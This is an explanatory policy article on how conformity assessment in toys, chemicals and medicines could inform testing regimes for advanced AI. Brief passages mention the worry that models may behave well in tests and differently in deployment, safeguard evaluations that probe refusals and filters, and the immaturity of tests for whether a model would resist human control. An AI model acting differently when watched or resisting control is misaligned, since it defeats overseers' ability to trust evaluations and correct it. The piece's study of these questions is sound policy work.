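# Technical standards and conformity assessment for advanced AI: what testing regimes for chemicals, construction materials and biometrics teach

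## What technical standards and conformity assessment are

A technical standard is an agreed document that sets requirements, test methods or management practices. It gives buyers, sellers and regulators a shared meaning for terms such as "strong enough" or "safe for a two-year-old". Conformity assessment means showing that a product, process or organisation meets such requirements. Together they govern the sale of goods as different as toys, cement and fingerprint readers. Governments are now trying to apply them to advanced AI, which here means the most capable general-purpose AI models and the systems and agents built on them.

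Most of the vocabulary comes from joint publications of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their vocabulary standard, *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020), defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". A specified requirement is a "need or expectation that is stated", whether in a regulation, a standard or a technical specification. The object of the assessment can be a product, a dataset, a claim, a person or an organisation, and the assessment can also show that the requirements are not fulfilled.

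Conformity assessment shows only that a product meets stated requirements, which may be the wrong ones. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of a coffee pot whose standard covers the electrical safety of the cord but not the heating element. Such a pot could pass every test and still give its owner a shock.

### One toy, from the law to the shop

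The European Union's new toy safety law, *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025), requires toys for children under 36 months, and any parts that come off them, such as a teddy bear's plastic eyes, to be too large for a child to swallow or inhale. (The law applies from 1 August 2030, according to *Tech Watch*, a bulletin from the testing company Eurofins. Until then, makers may still sell toys that meet the older directive.) No laboratory could test a toy against this requirement as written, because it doesn't specify dimensions or how hard a child pulls.

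The standard sets out the details that the law leaves open. *Safety of toys* (EN 71-1), from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), contains both requirements and test methods. Its 2013 edition counts soft toys for cuddling as toys for children under 36 months, even if the label gives a higher age. According to the European Commission's guidance on an earlier edition, any component that comes off during the tests must not fit into a "small parts cylinder", which is used to check for choking hazards.

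The test method then specifies how to check whether a toy meets the requirement. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) also uses a cylinder, which its *Small Parts* describes as approximating the fully expanded throat of a child under three. Before using the cylinder, the laboratory drops, bends, twists, pulls and squeezes the toy to imitate a child's handling. The forces applied depend on whether the toy is for children up to 18 months or from 18 to 36 months, and a toy for both groups undergoes the stricter version of each test. Under CPSC's *16 CFR Part 1501* (2012), the tester then places each detached piece in the cylinder separately. The toy fails if any piece fits entirely inside, in any orientation and without compression.

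The main advantage of such a rule is that two laboratories testing the same bear should reach the same verdict. Some of its exclusions might surprise a parent, though. The US test ignores detached pieces made entirely of fabric, yarn or string, so a bear does not fail for shedding a felt nose.

The manufacturer must then assess the bear, which under the European Union's regulation starts with analysing its hazards. The manufacturer may check its own production if it has followed harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law, and it counts here only if its reference has appeared in the EU's Official Journal. If the manufacturer has not followed such standards, it must send the bear to a notified body, which examines it and issues a certificate that is reviewed at least every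 five years. A notified body is an organisation that an EU country has designated to assess products under EU law.

On either route, the manufacturer creates a digital product passport, an electronic record stating that the toy complies, and so takes legal responsibility for its compliance. The manufacturer also puts the CE marking on the bear before sale. On the self-assessment route, the marking is based only on the manufacturer's own assessment, although shoppers often mistake it for official approval.

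The last stage is market surveillance, the checks that public authorities make on products already on sale. An authority can demand the technical file, normally within 30 days. If the manufacturer fails to meet the rules on that file, the authority can order a test by a notified body at the manufacturer's expense. The European Commission's *Commission's 2025 Safety Gate Report shows increased action against dangerous products* (2026) counts 4,671 alerts about dangerous non-food products in 2025, a record. Toys made up 16% of them, and choking was the risk in 9% of all alerts. The Commission reads the record as a sign that the alert system works better, but more alerts could equally mean more dangerous goods. According to the recitals of the new toy regulation, many unsafe toys remain on the market, so the checks before sale evidently do not catch everything.

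### Who does what

ISO/IEC defines testing, auditing and certification as different activities, though people use the words almost interchangeably in everyday speech. The table shortens the definitions and adds what each activity might involve for the bear.

| Term | Meaning | For the bear |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Determining a characteristic by following a procedure | A laboratory pulls at the eyes and tries loose pieces in the cylinder |
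| Inspection | Examining an object and judging its conformity, by professional judgement where the requirements are general | An inspector looks over a finished batch for weak seams |
| Audit | Gathering information and evaluating it objectively against requirements | An auditor goes through the factory's quality records |
| Declaration | A statement of conformity by the provider | The manufacturer states that the bear complies |
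| Certification | A statement of conformity by an independent third party | A notified body issues a certificate |
| Accreditation | A third party's statement that an assessment body is competent, impartial and consistent | A national accreditation body vouches for the notified body |

Testing, inspection and audit only produce information. A test report on a toy bear, for example, might record that an eye came off. Someone must still review that evidence, decide whether the bear meets the requirement and sign a statement of that decision. A published AI benchmark score is likewise a test result. It often comes with no stated requirement and no signed statement that the system meets one.

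The chain of checks ends with accreditation bodies. According to Carnahan and Phelps, these bodies declare their own conformity with the standard that governs them, and staff from similar bodies assess one another. However, people at this level have much less to gain from any one product than those lower in the chain.

The same vocabulary sorts assessors by their interest in the result. A first party provides the product (or is itself the object of the assessment). A second party has a user's interest in it, as a purchaser does. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest. Under the ISO/IEC text, an outside consultant who acts on the provider's behalf and under its control is still a first party, so a specialist firm that evaluates a model on those terms counts as the developer testing itself. The text also lists regulators as examples of second parties, because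 they represent the users' interest. A government institute that tests AI models to protect the public would probably be a second party too, even if it is independent of the developer.

Regulators differ on how far they trust the first party's own assessment. The EU lets the maker of the bear do its own assessment if it follows the right standards, while the CPSC, as Carnahan and Phelps note, calls for independent third-party testing of children's products. As a rule of thumb, Carnahan and Phelps consider a supplier's declaration suitable where a failure would do little harm, where penalties are an effective deterrent, or where authorities can remove bad products from the market.

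### Four kinds of standard

A standard can specify how a product is made or how it must perform. A prescriptive standard, which Carnahan and Phelps call a design standard, might require a water pipe to be copper of a given gauge and diameter. An inspector can check that with simple tools, but a manufacturer with a better pipe in stainless steel cannot sell it as conforming. A performance standard would instead set the pressure that the pipe must withstand and leave the material and design to the manufacturer. Carnahan and Phelps prefer performance standards where possible because they leave room for innovation. But a performance standard is only as good as its test, and an unreliable pressure test would let manufacturers sell bad pipes as conforming.

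A test-method standard specifies how to measure something and can leave the pass mark to another document. For example, the American procedures for dropping, twisting and pulling toys set out the forces for each age group, but the pass mark is in a separate part of the code, in the rule about the cylinder. These procedures are regulations and so not voluntary, but a voluntary test-method standard has the same form. One document can also combine several kinds of standard, as EN 71-1 does by including both requirements and test methods.

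A management-system standard sets requirements for an organisation. The best-known example is ISO 9001, on quality management, and ISO/IEC 42001 is the equivalent for AI. An auditor who certifies a company against one of these standards has examined how the company is run, and the certificate covers only that.

Management-system certification matters more for AI than one might expect. In *AI Certification*, Kuch and Kirmes of DAkkS, Germany's national accreditation body, argue that assessors can examine complex models such as deep neural networks only indirectly, through management systems and monitoring, because science has not yet settled how to measure the properties that matter. They call management-system certificates "the only trust anchor available" for such models. That may well be a fair description of the present state of measurement, but the certificates provide weak assurance,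 because two developers could hold identical ones and release models that differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

Publishing a standard does not oblige anyone to follow it, but a legislature can make it compulsory. According to The Toy Association's *Statement on Small Parts Regulation*, the US Congress did this in 2008 with ASTM F963, the national toy safety standard. All toys sold in the United States must now conform to it.

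The EU prefers a softer approach, the presumption of conformity. Its laws state "essential requirements" in general terms, like the one about swallowing. The Commission then asks one or more of the three European standards organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to turn those requirements into technical detail. It assesses the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal. The law then presumes that a product that follows the standard meets the requirements the standard covers. The standard stays voluntary, but if a company follows it, the burden moves to the authorities to disprove conformity, according to the Commission's guidance on AI standards.

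A standard creates a presumption of conformity only once its reference appears in the Official Journal, which can be months or even years after the standards body publishes it. Publication by the standards body is not enough, though people often suppose it is. The standards blogger adamleonsmith points out in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that the European standards organisations could in theory adopt a text that is "gibberish, blank, or plain wrong".

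Toymakers faced this gap in 2026. STC's *New Version of EN71-1 for Toy Safety is Published* (2026) reports that CEN released a new edition of EN 71-1 on 28 January. In February, SGS's *EN 71-1:2026 Published for Mechanical and Physical Toy Requirements* (2026) gave no date for the edition's appearance in the Official Journal. Until it appears there, a company that follows the new edition gets no presumption of conformity from it. The company may still offer the standard as evidence, as it may any other specification, but must itself show how each clause corresponds to the legal requirements.

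The new toy regulation also allows the European Commission, in exceptional cases, to write "common specifications" if standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or produce an inadequate text. These specifications carry the same presumption of conformity as standards.

### AI evaluations, models and systems

The closest AI equivalent to the pull test on the bear's eyes is the evaluation, a test of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or can be prevented from doing. A capability evaluation might test whether a model can find and exploit a flaw in a piece of software. Testers want to know the most the model can do, so the result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort they make to bring out its full ability. A tendency evaluation measures what the model does when it has a choice, such as how often it invents a source or conceals a mistake. In a safeguard evaluation, people or programs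 try to get past the refusals, filters and monitoring that should block dangerous uses.

A reassuring result can therefore mislead in a different way for each kind of test. A model that fails a capability test may lack the capability, or the testers may not have tried hard enough to elicit it. Good behaviour in a tendency test may not carry over to situations that the test left out, and a safeguard that withstood attacks for a week may fail against a more patient attacker. None of these tests is conformity assessment until somebody has stated a requirement that the result must meet.

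It also matters whether the tester examines an AI model or the whole system built around it. Suppose the toymaker puts a microphone and a speaker into the bear and connects it to a general-purpose AI model. The model is the trained network, which many other companies may also use. The system is everything the child interacts with: the model, the toymaker's instructions, the filter on the model's answers, the voice and any memory of earlier conversations. Tests of the model alone show what it might do in any product built on it, but they cannot show whether the bear's filter still works after an hour of conversation. Good results for the bear also reveal little about a product in which another company uses the same model without the filter and gives it access to the web.

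Kuch and Kirmes distinguish between models, datasets and complete systems. An assessor can inspect, validate or test a model, and can inspect or test a dataset, while certification applies to the complete system and includes continued surveillance. They hold that the general procedures for certifying AI are largely in place, as an accreditation body might be expected to think. But they are just as firm that AI lacks an agreed measure of bias in a dataset, for instance, and an agreed threshold at which a model counts as "robust".

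The EU's AI Act divides its rules along the same line. High-risk AI systems follow the pattern of product law. They must meet requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality and human oversight, and harmonised standards, still in preparation, are meant to provide the presumption of conformity. Providers of general-purpose AI models have separate obligations. The European Commission has endorsed a voluntary code of practice to help them comply, but it does not carry that presumption. Both sets of rules can apply to one product. The company that supplies the bear's model would be responsible for the model, while the bear itself would count as high-risk if an AI system served as one of its safety components and the toy required third-party assessment. Under the EU's toy regulation, such a toy remains high-risk even where harmonised standards allow its maker to opt out of that assessment.

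## Which regulated sectors advanced AI can be compared with

A teddy bear is easy to test. Everyone knows that a child can choke on a loose eye, and the harm is immediate. The bears sold in shops are the same as the one tested in the laboratory, they have one main use, and they cannot detect that they are being tested. Advanced AI differs on nearly all of these points, so anyone designing tests for it also has to look at products that are harder to test.

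### Five questions to ask of a sector

People need to understand a hazard before they can specify what to measure. Until they do, testers can only look for problems in general, and finding none is weak evidence of safety.

How long a test result stays valid depends on how stable the product is. A chemical tested ten years ago is normally the same today, though nanomaterials complicate this because particle size can change how a substance behaves. An AI developer may change a model several times a year, and its customers can then change it again.

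When harm appears quickly, regulators can leave more of their work until after a product is sold. Complaints about a toy that breaks arrive within days, so a recall can still prevent most of the injuries. When a substance causes cancer after twenty years, there are no early complaints to prompt a recall.

A product is also easier to test if it has one intended use, since most tests imitate use. A toy-testing laboratory can roughly reproduce how a two-year-old handles a stuffed bear, but no laboratory can reproduce everything that people do with a general-purpose model.

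Finally, some products can react to being tested. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, mention the worry that training may encourage advanced models to behave well in tests and differently in real use. Cement cannot do this, although its manufacturer can send the laboratory a sample that is better than its usual product.

The answers in the table are rough, and a specialist could argue with most of them.

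| Sector | Hazard understood? | Stable product? | Harm shows quickly? | One intended use? | Can react to a test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | Well for some substances, poorly for many | Yes | Often not | Often not | No |
| Construction materials | Mostly | Yes, but batches vary and materials age | Collapse does, decay does not | Usually | No |
| Biometrics | Mostly: false matches and missed matches | Until the next software update | False refusals do, false acceptances may not | One task, many settings | No, but impostors adapt |
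| Medicines | Mostly | Yes | Common side effects do, rare ones may not | Yes, for each approval | No |
| Computer security | Partly, as new attacks keep appearing | No | Often not, since intruders hide | Often not | Rarely, but attackers adapt |
| Advanced AI | Partly | No | Depends on the harm | No | Yes |

Medicines are least like AI models in the two respects that seem to make them best suited to testing before sale. A drug is a fixed molecule, and, as Carpenter and Ezell point out, regulators know where to look for most of the things that could go wrong, such as liver damage.

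Computer security is the closest comparison to advanced AI, but passing a security test does not mean that a program is secure. Chemicals, like advanced AI, have many uses and can cause harm that is slow to appear. In biometrics, errors are simple to define, so testers can count them. Designers of AI testing regimes will probably do better to borrow individual methods from different sectors than to look for the one sector that AI most resembles.

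### What earlier comparisons found

Several groups have already looked for lessons in other sectors. In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, offered to pay for case studies of standards that serve public welfare and not just company profits. Karnofsky wanted hard cases, with high stakes, adversarial audits or rules more complicated than a checklist, and also asked for failures, such as the bond ratings that misstated credit risk. Authors did not need to be experts in the sector, and the offer covered up to 50 hours of work per study.

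The public list that Karnofsky released in 2024 has 40 entries. Six concern nuclear matters, five finance and four aviation. Others are more unusual, such as doping controls in boxing and the precautions against moon life during Apollo 11. The list came without general conclusions, so it is more a reference collection than a finding. It also has little on the sectors in the table. Its two entries on the chemical industry cover a voluntary industry code and the protection of plants from terrorists, and no entry covers biometrics or the strength of building materials.

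The other two projects did draw conclusions. Two American think tanks, the Center for a New American Security and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), held five workshop sessions between July and October 2022. Invited speakers presented the history of standards in banking, workplace safety, cybersecurity, green building and medical devices to people from universities, companies, nonprofits and governments. Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues (2023), in *Repurposing the Wheel*, distilled the discussions into six findings. Microsoft, for its part, gathered outside experts on eight fields in December 2024 and published their case studies the next year, with its own summary in Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*. (There are narrower comparisons too, such as Stein and colleagues' of nine auditing regimes and the Carnegie Endowment's of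 standards.)

These projects are not fully independent of one another. Carpenter co-wrote Microsoft's case study on pharmaceuticals, Ezell wrote one on planetary protection for Karnofsky's collection, and Open Philanthropy funded both that collection and the paper by Carpenter and Ezell. The workshops and Microsoft's project also rely on experts' accounts of their own fields, which are weaker evidence than a comparison of how much harm each regime prevented.

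Microsoft reports that civil aviation, medical devices, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals require strict testing before a product is used. This gives strong assurance, but it is expensive and slow to adapt, and it relies on decades of detailed technical standards, often written after well-documented failures. In cybersecurity and banking, by contrast, much depends on how a system or bank interacts with a changing environment, so regulators use tests more to learn about risk than to decide who may sell. A bank stress test, for example, estimates whether a bank would survive a hypothetical recession.

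Each approach tends to fail in its own way. Stress tests cover only the disasters that somebody thought of. Carpenter and Ezell recall that the tests run before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Strict testing before sale can leave too little effort for checks afterwards. Drugmakers promised 85 follow-up studies of the new drugs that the US regulator approved in 2008, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of them.

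The workshops also identified a risk with products that change gradually. In the United States, a medical device can get faster approval if it is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier device, known as its predicate. Each new version may differ only slightly from the last, but after enough versions the device on sale may have little in common with the one originally tested. Narayanan and colleagues call this "predicate creep". Some predicates never went through approval because they were on the market before the current process existed. One proposed remedy is to exclude predicates more than ten years old, but older devices tend to be simpler and better understood, so this might exclude some of the safest ones.

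Predicate creep would be worse for AI because developers cannot easily tell whether a small change is harmless. A device engineer can usually trace a risk to a particular feature, such as an electric current above a certain strength, but AI developers have no comparable theory of how a change in training data or model size will affect behaviour. Even an unchanged system may behave differently in a new setting.

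All three projects also show that early choices are hard to reverse. The experts in Microsoft's study agreed that the first design of a testing regime is hard to undo. Karnofsky saw this in farm animal welfare, where people who revise a standard seem to try to keep roughly as many companies participating as before, so the first draft determines how demanding the standard will remain. The workshop's speakers said that a new American workplace safety rule can take 10 to 12 years. An AI regulator therefore can't count on fixing a bad first draft later, but it also can't wait for the science to mature.

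International rules let the most important banks choose, within a range, how much debt to carry, and the banks typically choose the maximum. Narayanan and colleagues conclude from the banking session that if a standard allows a range, its writers should expect most companies to choose the more profitable end.

Microsoft also reports that experts on genome editing and nanoscience, which are general-purpose technologies like AI, found it difficult to set risk thresholds in the abstract. They found risks easier to assess once the technology was applied to a particular use. This conclusion is convenient for a company that sells general-purpose technology, although Microsoft still wants models tested as well as the systems built on them. But the AI Now Institute, a research group that is usually critical of large technology companies, reached a similar view when it examined medicines.

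### Whether AI should have its own FDA

People who want stronger rules for AI most often compare it with medicines. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a new drug may go on sale, and proposals for "an FDA for AI" would give an agency the same power over AI models.

The United States came close to adopting this idea in 2026. In May Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that models should be released only once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). Two weeks later President Trump called off the signing of a planned order on AI security on the day of the ceremony (Görgen, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, 2026). An order in June set up a voluntary scheme instead.

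More proposals have followed. In October, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called for FDA-style approval (Shibu 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). The newest proposed law, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, published on 4 December, would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys certain AI systems and would ban the most dangerous ones.

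Carpenter and Ezell call the FDA's method "approval regulation", in which the regulator requires tests before a product's release and uses the results to decide whether to allow it. This is much stricter than the EU's rules for the bear, which let a manufacturer that follows the right standards assess its own product. The FDA's two powers strengthen each other. Companies run trials the way the regulator wants because they need its approval. They also want a good reputation with it, because most of their future profits will come from drugs it has not yet approved.

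The method depends on several conditions, and AI makes all of them harder to meet. First, the regulator must be able to define the product. Doctors can pool the experience of thousands of patients because all of them took the same drug. An AI model's risks can change when someone trains it further or connects it to new tools, and it is unclear how much change makes it a new product that needs new approval.

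The regulator must also act before the danger arises. A drug that fails its trials harms nobody if it is never sold, but thieves could copy an unreleased AI model and use it. Approval at the point of sale might therefore come too late, and Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring it before a large training run.

Harms from AI are also harder to measure than harms from drugs. Drug regulators can estimate the probability of liver damage, but some AI harms have no known probability and nobody has imagined others. Supervision is another difficulty, since American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022 and AI developers faced no oversight on a comparable scale. Enforcement may be somewhat easier, because training the largest models takes so much computing power that authorities could detect it, but training methods that need less computing power would weaken that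 check.

Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement and the lack of well-established signs of catastrophic risk to be the greatest obstacles to approval regulation for advanced AI. They conclude that the conditions for it may not exist yet, but not that it is impossible.

AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) calls the comparison "a blunt metaphor" and takes no position on whether AI needs a new agency. It finds that FDA-style approval fits finished applications best, because a regulator can check whether an application is safe and does what its maker promises. Nobody can list all the possible harms of the underlying models in advance, so the way financial regulators handle risks to the whole banking system may be a better guide for those models. But as Carpenter and Ezell note, companies that build on someone else's model often lack the expertise and access to test it properly.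 AI Now's answer is to make developers document their models, which would help but would be a poor substitute for access.

AI Now's best argument for requiring approval before sale is that it produces knowledge. Companies learned how their drugs worked largely because they could not sell them without evidence. On this view, how little is known about AI is a reason to require approval, since developers have little incentive to find out more on their own. AI Now also wants proof that a product works, as the FDA does, because no one can weigh risks against unmeasured benefits. It acknowledges the FDA's faults, including reduced competition, staff who move between the agency and the companies, and dependence on fees from those companies.

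The power to refuse approval is also open to abuse. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that officials would use it to punish companies they dislike, and that the danger is greater for a product that creates speech. This objection is serious for a regulator that decides case by case, but less so for one that applies a published test with a fixed pass mark. The United States has so far not taken the second approach. In August 2026 the White House refused to publish the framework for evaluating models that it had reviewed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

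Compulsory approval may have no legal basis. In a Lawfare podcast, the former White House AI adviser Dean Ball discussed why the executive branch has no clear authority to require vetting before release. This may partly explain the interest in financial regulation as an alternative model. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration could soon agree on a body like FINRA, the private organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves under government supervision.

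### Whether evaluations deserve the authority of standards

All these comparisons treat an AI evaluation as the counterpart of a drug trial or a pull test. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, think that this gives evaluations "unearned authority".

They argue that people have reason to trust a standard because experts in the relevant field write it, a recognised body publishes it, and the people it affects have some chance to object before it is final. In other technical fields, an evaluation then checks a product against the standard, but in AI the evaluation comes first, and companies and governments talk about it as though it were the standard. New benchmarks appear constantly, there is little agreement on which suits which purpose, and a developer can choose the ones that make its model look good.

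The test's maker then gains the same borrowed authority. Abdu and Jacobs cite OpenAI, which describes itself as a leader in safety and points to its work on child protection, bias and elections. Those subjects have their own experts and involve political choices, such as whose harms count and which languages a test should cover. If a company settles such a choice in its own evaluation, the choice looks like a technical detail, and AI specialists end up making decisions that would otherwise fall to regulators or to experts in fields such as civil rights.

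Abdu and Jacobs add that the comparison with older industries can be used to postpone regulation. They cite the Senate testimony of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said that AI testing was far less developed than testing for cars and aeroplanes and asked for funding for measurement research. This reading is a little uncharitable, because Amodei was right about the state of the science. Kuch and Kirmes, who work for an accreditation body rather than a developer, say much the same.

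Abdu and Jacobs argue that making evaluations more like standards would not be enough, because a more official-looking test would make its political choices even harder to see. They want standards to come before evaluations, and the public and experts on each kind of harm to help write both. They concede that companies have captured standards bodies too, sometimes backing complicated standards to keep competitors out, and that "governance by evaluation is not the problem" in itself.

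The best reply comes from the history of medicines, where tests and standards developed together. According to Carpenter and Ezell, the American drug law of 1906 let the government inspect medicines and remove them from sale, but not block them beforehand. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and Congress did not require proof that a drug works until 1962. In between, researchers developed the pharmacology, statistics and clinical trials that made this requirement possible. If reformers had insisted on an agreed standard before anyone ran a trial, that standard would have had very little content.

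This addresses the complaint about the order of events, but not the one about authority. Drug companies paid for and ran trials, while a public agency increasingly decided which trials counted. An AI developer can often choose the test, run it and announce what the result means. An experimental evaluation is harmless as long as everyone treats it as an experiment, but it becomes a problem when someone presents it as proof that a model is safe.

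A more basic objection is that most sectors already knew what safety meant when they wrote their standards. The committee that wrote the toy standard agreed that toys should not choke children, so it only had to settle the size of the parts and the force used in the pull test. For AI, people disagree about the goal, for instance about what would make a model politically fair, and experience with testing materials such as cement will not resolve that disagreement.

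The objection is partly right, but it overstates the certainty in the other sectors. American law had regulated medicines for more than half a century before it required evidence that they worked. Regulators still often approve a drug because it shrinks tumours or lowers blood sugar, and researchers had to establish that these effects were reasonable stand-ins for longer or healthier lives. Much of the knowledge about safety in these sectors came from regulating them, often after a disaster. That precedent is worrying for AI because, as Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge, the world might not easily recover from the worst accidents.

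The objection matters more for some hazards than for others. Everyone agrees that a model does harm if it helps a criminal shut down a hospital's computers, and security testers already know a good deal about how to measure that ability. A regulator could reasonably write a requirement covering it now. There is much less agreement on how to tell whether a model would resist human control. Tests for that are still at the research stage, and setting a pass mark would give a false impression of how much is known.

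## Deciding which systems must be tested, and when to test them again

Regulators who know what to test for, such as a model's ability to attack a hospital's computers, still need a trigger, meaning a property or event that makes testing compulsory. A good trigger is one that a company knows before testing begins and cannot easily dispute. The EU's chemicals law, REACH, uses weight as its trigger.

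### Chemicals: more tonnes, more tests

Until REACH took effect in 2007, EU rules required companies to test new substances once they sold ten kilograms a year, but exempted the roughly 100,000 substances already on the market in 1981. This gave companies a reason to keep using old chemicals that nobody understood well. An AI law that exempted existing models would create the same incentive.

REACH covers both old and new substances, under the heading "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and supply data on its hazards. The company pays for the tests. Each tonnage band in the table adds requirements to those of the bands above it.

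| Tonnes a year, per company | Main tests added |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Flammability and other physical properties, skin and eye irritation, skin allergy, mutations in bacteria, short-term harm to water fleas and algae |
| 10 to 100 | A 28-day study in animals, a screening test for effects on reproduction, mutations in mammalian cells, short-term harm to fish; also a written safety assessment |
| 100 to 1,000 | A 90-day animal study, effects on unborn young in one species, long-term harm to fish and water fleas, build-up in living things |
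| Over 1,000 | Effects on unborn young in a second species, a longer study of reproduction, long-term harm to soil and sediment life, sometimes a cancer study |

Companies can skip a test if they give a good reason, for example that existing data on a very similar substance are sufficient. They must ask permission before running the long animal studies in the upper two bands, so that no animals die for a needless test. Britain kept this rule after leaving the EU, and HSE's *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)* describes how the British regulator examines each proposal. Requiring permission might also suit AI tests that are themselves risky, such as having novices rehearse the steps of making a biological weapon.

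Tonnage is a proxy for exposure, because the more of a substance there is in circulation, the more people are likely to touch or breathe it. It does not measure how poisonous the substance is, and the EU never relied on it alone. When REACH began, companies had until 2018 to register existing substances that they sold in small amounts, but those known to cause cancer, mutations or reproductive harm had to be registered by 2010, from one tonne upwards. Within a tonnage band, a bad result can also lead to more tests. For example, a substance that causes mutations in bacteria needs further investigation even if a company sells only two tonnes of it.

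The law's tonnage bands apply to each company separately, so a large combined total may not trigger stricter requirements. If fifty companies each import nine tonnes of a substance, 450 tonnes enter the EU, but each company only has to meet the requirements of the lowest band.

Companies that register the same substance normally have to submit their data jointly and share the cost, and they may not repeat a test on vertebrates that another company has already done. Something similar could work for AI, since many products may run on one model. The companies that make those products could share the results of the model's capability tests, though each would still have to test its own filters and tools. However, some chemical companies opt out of parts of the joint file, which ECHA lists among its continuing problems.

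Although the principle is called "no data, no market", ECHA first checks only that a registration is complete, and a company that hears nothing for three weeks may start selling. The agency examines the quality of the data later, and only for some files. By the end of 2025 it had checked 16,100 files, or 23.5% of all those submitted, according to CIRS Group's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations* (2026). In 2025 it carried out 190 full checks, covering more than 1,170 files, and 24 narrower checks.

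Those checks find a lot of gaps. ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases Five-Year Operation Report on REACH and CLP Regulations* gives the most recent totals. Over five years, the agency evaluated more than 10,000 files and issued 1,198 decisions, which demanded 6,693 further pieces of information. These numbers don't yield a failure rate, because one decision can cover many companies' files on the same substance. Figures from 2016 are easier to interpret. Citeline's *ECHA Report* (2017) states that 168 of that year's 183 new checks ended in a request for missing data.

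That is 92%, but ECHA picks many files because it suspects something is wrong with them, so the rate for all files is probably lower, though unlikely to be low. Cefic, the chemical industry's trade body, runs a voluntary programme in which companies review their old registrations. About 73% of the files reviewed in 2024 needed new information (Warmington, 2025, *CEFIC has issued its sixth progress report*), though some of those updates will have been minor.

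An AI regulator should expect a similar result if it accepts developers' safety files on trust and reads them afterwards. The trigger would make every developer above the threshold submit a file, but many of the files would be inadequate.

### Computing power as a trigger

AI laws mostly use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations performed to train a model, to decide which models must be tested. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Its developer must then evaluate the model, including by attacking its safeguards, and reduce the risks this reveals. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as its capabilities and number of business users.

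American states set the compute threshold ten times higher and require less of developers. *California SB 53* (2025) applies to "frontier models" trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heavier duties fall on developers whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Those companies must publish a safety framework and say how they assess catastrophic risks, but their models don't have to pass a test. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators responded to the bill's opponents by raising the revenue threshold and dropping a requirement for independent audits from 2030. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends this emphasis on transparency on the grounds that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

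Compute has the same practical advantages as tonnage. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and an authority can check the figure against electricity bills and chip purchases. But tonnage tracks how many people a substance may reach, while compute is supposed to track how dangerous the model is. The closest AI equivalent of tonnage would be the number of users, or perhaps revenue.

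A compute threshold goes out of date faster than a tonnage threshold, because a tonne is a fixed quantity of a chemical while developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of each operation. Epoch AI, a research group, measures this improvement by combining many benchmarks into one capability score and comparing it with the compute used to train each model. One estimate, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), is that efficiency increases about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about 15 months and fewer than 3 × 10^24 in two years. A fixed threshold would still cover the largest training runs, but more and more models with abilities that once worried legislators would fall below it.

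This problem already exists. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, adds that outside estimates of the company's training compute have usually been too high. The total includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to an Anthropic researcher's clarification reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

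A Claude model below the threshold of 10^26 operations is not a "frontier model" in California, however capable it is. The law probably still covers Anthropic, because a company that has trained even one model above the threshold counts as a frontier developer. But California requires developers to publish a report on a new release only if the model is above the threshold. The EU's lower threshold should still cover many of the models below California's, but it is hard to say how many, because Kaplan gives no figure for each model and says that some used considerably less than 10^26.

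The disclosure also weakens the objection that a proposed cutoff of 10^25 FLOPs is too low. Four days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, had criticised that cutoff as a burden on small developers that would help their richer rivals. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks put the leading models at around 10^27, a hundred times higher. If much of the frontier is really below 10^26, the gap for those models is less than tenfold. Sacks's worry about small developers still stands, and it gets worse if legislators keep lowering the cutoff to keep up with efficiency gains.

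Bands with increasing requirements would help here, because most of the trouble with a single threshold is that everything depends on where it is set. REACH can start at one tonne because it requires so little at that level. An AI law could likewise start at a low level of compute with a few cheap automated tests, and reserve expensive testing by human experts for models that score alarmingly high on them. A small developer would then pay little, and choosing the wrong threshold would matter less.

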